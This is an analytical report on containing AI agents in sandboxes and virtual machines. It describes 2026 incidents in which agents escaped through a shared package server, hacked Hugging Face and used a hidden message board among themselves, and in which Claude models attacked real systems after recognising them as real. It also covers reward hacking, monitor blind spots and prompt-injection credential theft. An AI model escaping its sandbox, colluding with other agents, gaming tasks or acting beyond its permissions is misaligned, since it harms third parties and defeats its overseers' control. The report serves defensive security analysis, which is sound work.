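The insurer's sandbox blocks most outside research, and a reader commenting under Schneier's post doubted that the agent would have had much success without such research. But a model can also use information from its training. In one of the unplanned escapes from SandboxEscapeBench, the model did not have to look up that a default login key existed or where the maker had published it.

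### Why the walls differ

A container shares its host's kernel, which handles hundreds of kinds of request. A serious bug in how the kernel handles any request the container is allowed to make can let the program inside escape. Careful configuration reduces the kinds of request allowed.

Taking over a VM's guest kernel does not alone give an attacker access to the host. The attacker also needs a flaw in software the guest can still reach, which here meant KVM, QEMU and the network library. QEMU emulates many devices, some of them decades old, and each one reads input that the guest controls. According to a commenter on Schneier's post, Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU maintainer, said that one affected feature was needed only for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 and should be retired.

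Removing features helped in the test, but the agent still escaped through the parts that remained. It found a QEMU flaw that it couldn't use because the flaw required a display and the VM had none. An access rule on the host blocked another route, which went through the printing service.

Firecracker removes most of the emulated devices. It uses neither QEMU nor the vulnerable network library, which contained two of the four flaws in the final escape. The other two were in KVM, which Firecracker also depends on. This probably explains why Firecracker was much harder to escape, and why the agent could still crash the host through its kernel, which remains part of Firecracker's trusted computing base.

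The delay between a fix and its installation mattered in every round. A fix first appears in the software's public source code. A Linux distribution's maintainers then have to notice it, adapt it to their older version and release it, and the system's owner has to install it. If nobody labels the fix as a security matter, the maintainers may never pick it up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers fix 12 relevant flaws a year and each fix takes 60 days to reach the insurer. On average the insurer's machine then has

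12 × 60/365 ≈ 2

open flaws whose fixes an attacker can already study. Cutting the delay to a week reduces the average to about 0.2. But if three of the 12 fixes go unrecognised and arrive only with a new version of Linux two years later, those three a year add another six open flaws on average. Installing updates on the day they appear does nothing about those six, which is why Trail of Bits now considers a fast-moving distribution a requirement.

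### Whether a virtual machine was ever a sandbox

Schneier offered no evidence beyond this test for his conclusion that a VM won't contain an agent. The conclusion is reasonable for an off-the-shelf VM and a capable agent that has hours to work and is free to choose its methods. It would be too strong as a claim about all virtual machines, because the same agent failed to escape Firecracker.

One reader replied that VMs "are not and never were sandboxes" and that people misuse them as such. Another pointed out that early VMs let several trusted systems share one computer, and recommended a separate machine with very limited communications instead. This history is partly true and may explain why VM software has so many features that a sandbox doesn't need. But VM makers now support using VMs to contain hostile code. QEMU's *Security*, which states the project's security requirements, covers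 cloud hosting and says that this use relies on the processor's virtualization features to run guest code safely. Microsoft also lists the separation between VMs as a security boundary.

The reply does contain useful advice about what to buy. If the insurer needs a barrier against its own agent, it should prefer software built mainly for that purpose, even if that software lacks convenient features.

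### Designs that assume a hostile agent

A guest and its hypervisor normally share a processor, where each can leave traces that the other may detect. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a computer that runs the AI model on its own processor cores and the hypervisor on others with separate memory. No wiring connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so a software mistake can't give them access to it. To use a disk or network, the model leaves a request in a small shared area, and the hypervisor decides whether to carry it out. The hypervisor can also pause the model, inspect its memory and cut its power.

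Guillotine has six levels of isolation: supervised operation, tighter restrictions, a complete block on communication, unplugging the cables, damaging the cables, and destroying the equipment by fire or flooding. Seven administrators control the level. Any three can tighten it, but five must agree to loosen it. A model would have to persuade five of them, either to loosen the controls or to prevent the others from tightening them.

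The owner of such a machine still has to trust the chips, the hypervisor's software, the physical switches and a detector that recognises misbehaviour. Mickens and colleagues want a mathematical proof of the hypervisor's software, like the one for seL4, but they leave the design of the detector open. The detector may be the hardest part, since being able to cut a cable is little use if nobody notices the misbehaviour in time. They present no prototype or measurements, so the design's cost and resistance to attack are still unknown.

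*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) considers the possibility that an agent takes over both its own VM and the host. The design uses two confidential VMs, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system. The agent runs in one, and the other, the Airlock VM, holds the network rules, the real passwords and the logs. The agent's VM has only two paths out, one for files and one for network connections, and both lead to the Airlock VM. The agent receives fake passwords, and the Airlock VM replaces them with real ones in approved requests.

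An agent that takes control of its own VM therefore can't change the network rules. It can't easily hide what it did either, because the Airlock VM copies its logs to an outside service that never deletes an entry. No new encrypted web connection proceeds until that service has a record of it. If the agent later takes over the Airlock VM as well, it can add false entries but can't erase the earlier ones.

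The team measured how much all this slowed down 12 office and coding tasks, running each task six times. The average time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or about 7%, and keeping the outside logs raised it to 95 seconds. The overall increase was small because most of a task's time is spent waiting for the AI model. The remaining local work took 33% longer, and the connection between the agent and the program that checks its requests carried 51–70% less data per second. These figures are approximate because no commercial processor with the necessary Arm technology was available, so the team used a development board that imitates it in software.

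Abdollahi and colleagues did not ask an agent to break out. They argue from Airlock's design that it is strong, and their argument depends on the processor, its firmware and everything inside the Airlock VM working correctly. That VM runs a full Linux kernel as well as the programs that check the agent's requests, so it is far too large to meet Anderson's requirement that people can test the mechanism completely. They also accept that an agent working with a compromised host could still send signals through timing or shared parts of the processor.

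Airlock's guarantees don't cover misuse of outside services that the rules allow, so the insurer's package server would still need protection of its own.

### What an escape test can prove

One successful escape shows that the agent can get out of that sandbox or virtual machine as it was configured for the test. It doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, or that it would try without instructions. In both SandboxEscapeBench and the Trail of Bits test, people told the agents to escape.

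A failed attempt is harder to interpret. The 3/n limit on the chance of success is accurate only for large numbers of attempts. For smaller numbers, the exact 95% limit after n independent failures is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After one failed attempt, the upper limit on the success rate is 95%. Trail of Bits appears to describe a single attempt on Firecracker, so its result rules out only a success rate above 95%. Five failures lower the limit to 45%, and 25 lower it to about 11%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each failed in roughly 25 attempts at the benchmark's hardest tasks. If those tasks are equally difficult, each model's success rate on them could still be as high as 11%.

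The limit applies only to the same model with the same budget. For some tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, the successful attempts all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that the attack takes a minimum amount of work. An agent that needs three million tokens to escape will fail every time if testers stop it at two million. A thousand such failures would seem to put the chance of escape below 0.3%, but a single longer run might still succeed. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that a lack of successes at one budget doesn't rule out a flaw. A failed test gives the insurer a lower bound on the work factor. Escaping takes that model more effort than the testers allowed, by an unknown amount.

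Testers also have to check that the agent was trying to escape. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its attempts, far less often than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in its training may have weakened its skills, but it also gave up early in 92% of its failures, often after asking for authorisation or declining to continue. Its low score therefore understates what it could do for someone who got round its refusals, as a criminal who hijacked the insurer's agent would have reason to try.

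Testers can learn more from an agent's failure to escape if they give it help it wouldn't normally have, such as the package server's source code or a hint about where to look. If the agent still can't get out, that is stronger evidence that an agent without the help would fail too. An escape is harder to interpret, because the testers have to repeat the attempt without the help to find out whether it made the difference.

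## The 2026 escapes and the dispute over what failed

In the tests of containers and virtual machines, people told the agents to escape. During 2026, agents at several organisations got onto the internet or broke into other people's computers although nobody had told them to leave their environment. The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August.

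OpenAI gave each run its own container in a research environment. Two services connected the containers to the outside. A package server running JFrog's Artifactory fetched software packages for the agents, and a web cache let some runs fetch web pages. The insurer's setup is much the same but has no web cache.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

An agent first wrote a stray file to the package server on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files stored on Google Drive. It had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended this. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried and failed to get internet access through the package server. The boundary held that day, but the assumption that every task had a permitted solution was wrong.

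On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that agents in other containers might have the file, and left a note for them on the package server. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. They didn't have to break anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same login. OpenAI had assumed that separate containers would keep the agents apart.

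By 26 May, partly with information from the board, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the package server. The same day, agents in an unrelated run used the web cache and login tokens that users had left exposed in public to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI had provided the cache for getting content from the web, but it also let agents change things on other people's sites.

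Around this time an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the team did nothing about it.

On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, used a previously unknown flaw to give the shared login administrator rights. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a scan of the research network. Staff traced the scan to the test and saw that its agents were using the package server as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run, which broke the assumption that somebody would act on an alarm.

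Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought the package server down. Responders investigated the next day, found unauthorised accounts, and took the server offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the paths it knew were vulnerable. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response still didn't understand the importance of the message board, although the staff who handled the June alarm had seen it.

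The repair depended on the server having no other flaw that the agents could find. Three early attempts to get through the rebuilt server failed, but just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. Later that day they restarted the message board by writing messages in folder names. In Lampson's terms, this was a storage channel, the kind he doubted anyone could list completely. Some of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use.

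On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through the package server instead. The sandbox had failed to contain the agent, and although the network rule was enforced, the agent bypassed it through a service the rule permitted.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

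The agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. On 10 July one found 14 users' login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Hugging Face's systems automatically process the datasets users upload, and on 11 July agents ran their first commands on those systems by uploading hostile datasets. The assumption that the system could safely open any file a user sent had failed.

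Less than 13 hours later, agents had gone from running code in one place to having administrator-level control of several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

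At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about unusual account activity, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape from a package server's container onto the machine running it. According to Green, the flaw had been public for weeks, and OpenAI hadn't fixed it when it rebuilt the server. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

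Agents first reached the internet through the package server nearly eight weeks before OpenAI stopped the test. They also found at least four previously unknown flaws in that program, which supports the suspicion that the insurer's package server warrants more concern than its better-known software.

### What held

The agents also used Modal, a company that rents out computing power. One of Modal's customers had put an application online that anyone could use without logging in. An agent took over the application and gained full control inside the customer's container, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face from there. Modal's technology chief told Reuters that neither Modal's platform nor its isolation was compromised (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2026).

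This is Modal's own judgement, though OpenAI repeats it without objection. It is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the container already had the internet connection the agents were seeking, so they may never have seriously tried to escape.

Other controls held at least for a while. The direct connection was refused on 9 July, and OpenAI's repairs blocked later attempts to become administrator of the package server by the old route. That access was regained on 13 July through a new flaw. At Hugging Face, the system denied an agent's attempt to use one stolen credential to reach a wider set of secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

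### Why the agents kept trying

OpenAI concluded that the agents were cheating on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that were allowed more reasoning also tended to be more likely to join the board.

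Training had encouraged this. In one case, an agent had to post on a practice website with a particular time stamp, but the site had no option for setting it. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had full control of the machine, and used that control to change the time. It got the same reward as it would have for an honest solution. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

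Most of the damage came from agents that OpenAI had told to hack, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The insurer may find that reassuring, but the attempt of 8 May began with a spreadsheet, and the insurer could easily give its own agent a task that depends on a file outside the sandbox.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude's task was to attack a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

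Claude got out through a connection that was open from the start, so no barrier had to fail. The mistake was assuming that somebody had closed it. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Watching the agents' behaviour was a much less sensitive check. The problem appeared in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a few hundred trial runs would probably have missed it.

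The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further in.
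- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found while preparing transcripts for an outside review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, since Claude said it believed everything was a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let it continue. It still believes that none of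 the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, rather than connected to it by a wrong setting.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

### Smaller cases

On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot through the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses. Almost every connected machine needs this seemingly harmless service, but its queries and responses can carry other information. Green reports that OpenAI then paused further training runs of its latest internal model. In another case from 2026, agents used read-only internet access to write to a dormant wiki. The web cache had failed in a similar way in May.

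The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). Anthropic says it plans to examine the transcripts of the incident the institute reported from its tests of Claude Mythos 5.

### How often agents try to leave

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), which Anthropic published in November 2026, describes an experiment on whether agents leave a sandbox when they have the chance. The experiment gave Claude models routine work in sandboxes with a deliberate, easy-to-find weakness. Something useful for the task, such as a password or a file, was outside. The test has more than 1,700 scenarios built on 26 sandboxes, from light process isolation to full virtual machines. Some tasks are impossible without leaving the sandbox. The instructions may ask the agent to search thoroughly or stress that the work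 is urgent, but they never permit it to leave. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the weak one so an agent that gets out can't do real harm.

The experiment measured looking outside separately from misusing what was there. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that misuse means using the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows. The four newest models looked outside, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6–1.6%. Misuse was far more common in two earlier models, at 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

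Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68–96% when the researchers described it to the model and added six rules, such as to stop and report if the model lacked access it needed. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the newest models then reached outside in about 2% of cases or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox also helped. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that misuse fell to zero in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5 when the researchers combined the rules, the reporting tools and a filter that checks each command before it runs.

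OpenAI found something similar after its own incident. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its previous level. Telling an agent where the boundary lies takes little effort, so the insurer should do it.

Anthropic warns that these rates don't estimate how often agents leave an ordinary sandbox in real use, because it built every scenario to tempt the agents to leave. The models also often suspected they were being tested. Sonnet 5.5 said so in 67% of scenarios, and the researchers can't tell whether suspicion made the models more cautious. If it did, the models might behave worse when they don't suspect a test.

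If the insurer's work were as tempting as these scenarios, a 2% chance per run would give about a 70% chance of at least one attempt in 60 runs. An attempt isn't an escape, and most of these might be no more than a look at a file outside the sandbox. But the insurer shouldn't assume that its agent will never try to reach outside the sandbox. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that Anthropic tells customers in its documentation for managed agents that the model's behaviour is not a security control.

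### The causes, sorted

Several of the cases had more than one cause, so the OpenAI incident appears in most rows of the table.

| Cause | Where it occurred | Could the owner have known? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the wall | Agents took over the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July, and left a package server container on 19 July | The kernel flaw used on 19 July was public |
| A permitted service that reached too far | OpenAI's package server and web cache, the name lookups of 20 September, the dormant wiki | OpenAI knew by July that agents were attacking the package server, but several of its flaws were new |
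| A wrong setting | All four Anthropic incidents | Yes, by testing the connection |
| An exposed credential | Login tokens of Hugging Face users, and an account at a storage company that OpenAI doesn't name | The tokens were public, but they belonged to other people |
| An ignored alarm | The message board seen in late May, and the alarm of 27 June | Yes |

Permitted services were the most common way across a working network boundary, and even the best micro-VM would not have closed the route used on 26 May.

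The exposed credentials determined how much damage the agents could do once they were out, whereas the other causes helped them get out. OpenAI had no control over those credentials.

### The argument that the sandboxes were badly built

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the head of Coder argues that poorly built sandboxes are common and easy to escape, and that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. Coder sells environments for software developers and their AI agents, so it gains if customers think their present sandboxes are inadequate. The security specialists Jake Williams and Dan Guido have also blamed the way the sandboxes were built. On this view, the incidents resulted from careless engineering and are weak evidence about how well isolation can work.

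The sorted cases mostly support the claim about carelessness. Ordinary good practice would have addressed the wrong setting, the ignored alarms and the unpatched kernel. It would not have addressed the unknown flaws in the package server, although copying the packages inside in advance would have prevented those flaws from opening a route to the internet.

OpenAI's response is the best evidence that a stronger sandbox was possible. On 20 July, OpenAI moved all the research runs into micro-VMs, cut off their outgoing connections and blocked access to the package server, which it later removed from that environment. These measures would have blocked the route used on 26 May. They also temporarily stopped some legitimate work, which is presumably why OpenAI hadn't taken them earlier.

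Critics can fairly say that the boundaries were reliable in the conditional sense, but the cases are still evidence about isolation because the insurer has to know how often the conditions hold in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both believed that their environments were isolated, and an insurance company will probably not be more careful than they were, since both have large security teams and good reasons to take escapes seriously.

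If critics call a sandbox "badly built" only after something has escaped from it, no escape could ever count against isolation, so they need a standard they can apply beforehand. TechRadar's article accepts this point and recommends a scheme from March 2026 that scores a sandbox on seven layers, including its network boundary, its handling of passwords and its logs. The scheme rates strength from 0 to 4, where 0 means no enforcement, 1 means a restriction that the program can ignore, and 4 means one that is built into the structure.

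A scheme like this would help the insurer compare products, but it might have missed OpenAI's main problem. The network boundary in front of OpenAI's agents correctly blocked direct connections. The weakness was in a shared server that many sandboxes were allowed to reach. To catch that, an assessor has to examine every service the sandbox can reach, and every service those services can reach.

### Green's argument about shared channels

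Green describes his post as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments. His own concern is a worm, a program or text that copies itself from one victim to the next. This concern would hold even if every sandbox were well built.

A worm made of text needs a message that hijacks the agent that reads it and an agent that passes the message on. OpenAI's alignment researchers have released evidence that models will spread prompt injections that copy themselves, although Green says nobody has yet seen one in the wild. The remaining evidence comes from the Hugging Face incident. In the passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. He then asks readers to replace the cache with email, Slack or shared documents, and the training runs with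 personal assistants that belong to different people, which would bring together all the ingredients of a worm.

A sandbox around each assistant wouldn't prevent this. The message arrives through an inbox the assistant is supposed to read and leaves through an outbox it is supposed to use, so the sandbox is never breached.

The OpenAI case supports the claim that shared channels matter. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes, alongside impossible tasks and the models' persistence. Risk estimates that treat runs as isolated can also be far too low when the runs share what they find. Suppose an escape requires four discoveries, agents can make them in any order, and each run has a 10% chance of making each one. A run working alone succeeds one time in 10,000, so 60 separate runs have a 0.6% chance of an escape. If the runs share what they find, each discovery has to happen only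 once among the 60, and the chance of finding all four is about 99%. Real discoveries often depend on earlier ones, which slows the agents down, but the difference would still be very large.

Anthropic's incidents don't fit Green's argument, because they show that agents can do damage without sharing anything. Each incident involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate.

The step from a package cache to email is also less certain than the rest. OpenAI's agents came from the same company, had similar training and were working on the same test, and OpenAI thinks training them to collaborate made them more willing to use the board. Assistants that belong to strangers may trust each other's messages less. A worm spreads only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. At the 0.1% success rate Anthropic reported for single prompt injection attempts against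 Opus 4.7, a hijacked assistant would have to send more than 1,000 messages before its owner noticed. That would be a lot for one person's assistant, but not for one that handles a company's mail. It would need to send far fewer if the message were better or the targeted model weaker.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Better engineering would have prevented most of what happened in 2026, as critics of the sandboxes argue, but Green is right that improving each sandbox leaves the permitted channels between them open. The insurer could avoid this problem for now by running one agent at a time and giving it a fresh copy of the packages for each run, but the problem would return as soon as two agents shared a folder.

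OpenAI concluded from its investigation that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and that each goal needs several controls that work independently. The controls around its agents on 9 July were not independent. The container, virtual machine and network rule all let traffic through to the same package server, so an agent that could get through the server didn't need to defeat the network rule.

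## Insiders and hijacked agents: actors who already have access

OpenAI's agents got out through the package server because the network rules allowed them to use it. An insurance company's staff have even less need to bypass security controls. A claims handler opens medical histories every day, and access-control software can check whether the handler has permission, but not whether they intend to settle a claim or sell the file.

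When an insider leaks a file, every part of the system may be working as designed. The insider had permission to cross the security boundary, so there is no defect to report or update to install. In an escape, by contrast, an actor gets past a restriction, so somebody can look for the flaw or wrong setting and fix it.

Stronger enforcement does little to stop someone who already has access, but narrower permission can help. Suppose a claims handler may open all of an insurer's million claims but needs only 40 a day. A better sandbox or a separate network would still leave all of them open to the handler. If the system opens only the files assigned that day, the handler sees about 10,000 in a working year, or 1% of the total. The handler can still remember what is in those files. As Lampson remarked, leaks remain even after a system prevents all unauthorised access.

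### Three people with access

Edward Snowden was a contractor who helped run computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The NSA kept its classified network separate from the internet and required users to have security clearances. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) estimates that he took 1.5 million classified documents. According to the committee's *Snowden report highlights*, the mass downloading began on 12 July 2012, about ten months before he left for Hong Kong. If both are right, he took roughly 5,000 documents a day, far more than anyone could read.

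The usual account is that Snowden carried the files out on portable storage. According to Internet Law Commentary's *Edward Snowden*, the House intelligence committee found that the NSA let people use such devices without a work reason. A critic's notes on the full report, emptywheel's *Working Thread HPSCI’s Full Unbelievably Shitty Snowden Report* (2016), mention repeated complaints that the NSA hadn't fixed this, and a delay of more than a year before administrators had to work in pairs.

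The committee was hostile to Snowden. The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee’s Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* examined six claims the committee made about his honesty and called four "egregiously false". That is a reason to treat the committee's numbers with caution, but it has little bearing on the portable storage.

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had an account on the Pentagon's top-secret network, which is separate from the internet. He shared what he found there in chat rooms on Discord, a messaging service, first by typing it out and later by posting photos of printed pages. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

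The Air Force's inspector general concluded that people in the unit had confused access to the network with a "need to know", meaning a valid reason to read a particular document. Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023) reports that the Air Force disciplined 15 people. The inspector general listed a lack of supervision on night shifts as a contributing cause, in a passage quoted by Task & Purpose. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*, some members of the unit knew of up to four separate incidents of questionable behaviour. Benjamin (2023) writes in *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* that the inspector general considered their intentional failure to report such concerns a primary cause.

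Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer for the data centres that train large AI models. His job gave him access to confidential information about their hardware and software. According to the indictment, as reported in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, Google limited this information to a subset of employees, checked the identity of every device on its network, logged employees' file transfers and ran a system meant to detect leaks of confidential data.

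Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence summarised in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The original indictment, described in the department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, alleged that he avoided the leak detector by first copying the text into an ordinary note-taking program and changing its format. The detector apparently worked only if confidential text left in a form it could recognise.

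Google became suspicious only in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to another personal account. He told an investigator he wanted them as evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing, and security cameras showed a colleague had been scanning his badge at a Google office while he was away.

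A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* explains. The trade-secret convictions stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says that Ding is appealing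 too.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's August ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The theft still kept working for almost a year at one of the world's most capable technology firms. That should worry other companies, because it shows that the work factor for an insider can be very low.

The theft was also small. At 3,000 characters per page, 2,000 pages would be about 6 megabytes of text, less than a hundred-thousandth the size of a terabyte of model weights. The theft would probably have stayed under any limit on outgoing data, even one strict enough to protect the weights.

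The official findings support some of the judgements in this table more than others. No investigator tested what would have happened with a different control.

| Measure | Snowden | Teixeira | Ding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network separate from the internet | Already in place | Already in place | Impractical for his job |
| A ban on portable storage | Probably enough | No, he used paper and memory | No, he used the network |
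| A limit on how many documents one person can open | Probably enough | Probably not | Doubtful, because he spread the uploads over a year |
| Separate permission for each document | Partly, but administrators can often get round it | Probably enough | Partly, because he needed some of the files for his work |
| Uploads only to the company's own accounts | Not relevant | Not relevant | Would have blocked the route he used |

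No row covers all three cases. Teixeira would have been especially hard to stop once he had read a document, because he could retype it from memory. The best chance of stopping him was probably for his superiors to act on what his colleagues had already seen.

### How common insider breaches are

Estimates of the share of breaches that involve insiders vary widely by source. In its 2024 report on data breaches, the telecommunications company Verizon attributed about a third to people inside the organisation, up from about a fifth a year earlier. Most of these were mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. If mistakes made up three quarters of them, deliberate misuse of access caused about 9% of all breaches.

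The increase also doesn't show that staff became more careless. Verizon had begun to include data from more of the bodies that receive mandatory breach notices, and it thought this data gave a truer picture of how common mistakes are. Its earlier data came more from investigations of attacks, and a company is unlikely to hire investigators over a misaddressed email.

Even a perfect count of reported breaches would leave out insiders whom nobody catches. It would also give a spreadsheet sent to the wrong person the same weight as Snowden's 1.5 million documents. A criminal who logs in with a stolen password usually counts as an outsider, despite having the same access as the employee whose password it is. A hijacked AI agent is just as hard to classify, because an outside attacker is using an insider's access.

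### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, a programmer, described this kind of problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler ran on a machine that many customers shared. It kept statistics about its own use in a system folder, so it had permission to write there. The same folder contained the customers' billing records.

One customer, who had no permission to change the billing records, asked the compiler to save some output in the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file. It was, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

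Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone induces to use authority they don't have themselves. The compiler had both its own permissions and the customer's, and it used its own where only the customer's should have counted. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but it should have checked whether the customer, who chose the file, could.

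Hardy's solution was to combine a file's name with the permission to use it, in what computer scientists call a capability. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and couldn't have done so without having one.

Web developers later met the same problem in browsers. A malicious page may be able to make a visitor's browser send a request to a bank where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the login automatically, so the bank treats the request as the customer's own. Developers spent years building defences against this, but AI agents have brought the problem back. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes test attacks on several browsers with built-in AI agents. When a user asked for a summary of a malicious page, hidden instructions could make the agent fetch private information from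 another site where the user was logged in and pass it on. In another test, a direct message on Instagram was enough to extract the names of a user's contacts or parts of other messages.

### Why an agent is easy to confuse

Hardy's compiler could at least distinguish its own settings from the customer's request. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that an AI agent usually receives its developer's instructions and the material it works on as a single input. Prompt injection exploits this. When the insurer's agent reads a claim form, nothing in the input reliably separates the insurer's instructions from the claimant's text.

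In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, while attacks that the testers developed for that particular model succeeded in 81%. The model dated from October 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but the gap between them shows that a low score against old attacks can be very misleading.

CAISI also repeated attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% on a single attempt to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder than others to get the agent to do.

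Having a person approve the agent's work doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM team's 2025 tests of two commercial agent products. One product repaired software faults after a developer marked a fault report for it. Its makers argued that, by marking the report, the developer consented to everything the agent then did. But an outsider who could only file reports could hide instructions in them that the agent read and the developer couldn't see on the screen. The testers used this to take control of the agent's container, and from there they could reach copies of other customers' code.

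That outsider had no permission to change code or see the other customers' files, but the agent had permission to do both. The developer approved the request without understanding it, which added the developer's authority to the agent's.

### The prompt that an employee pasted

The May 2026 account in which Anthropic gives its prompt injection figures also describes a case where the instructions came from the user. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher used an email that looked like a colleague's routine request for help to trick an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like a list of set-up steps, but one step told Claude to read a file of login credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

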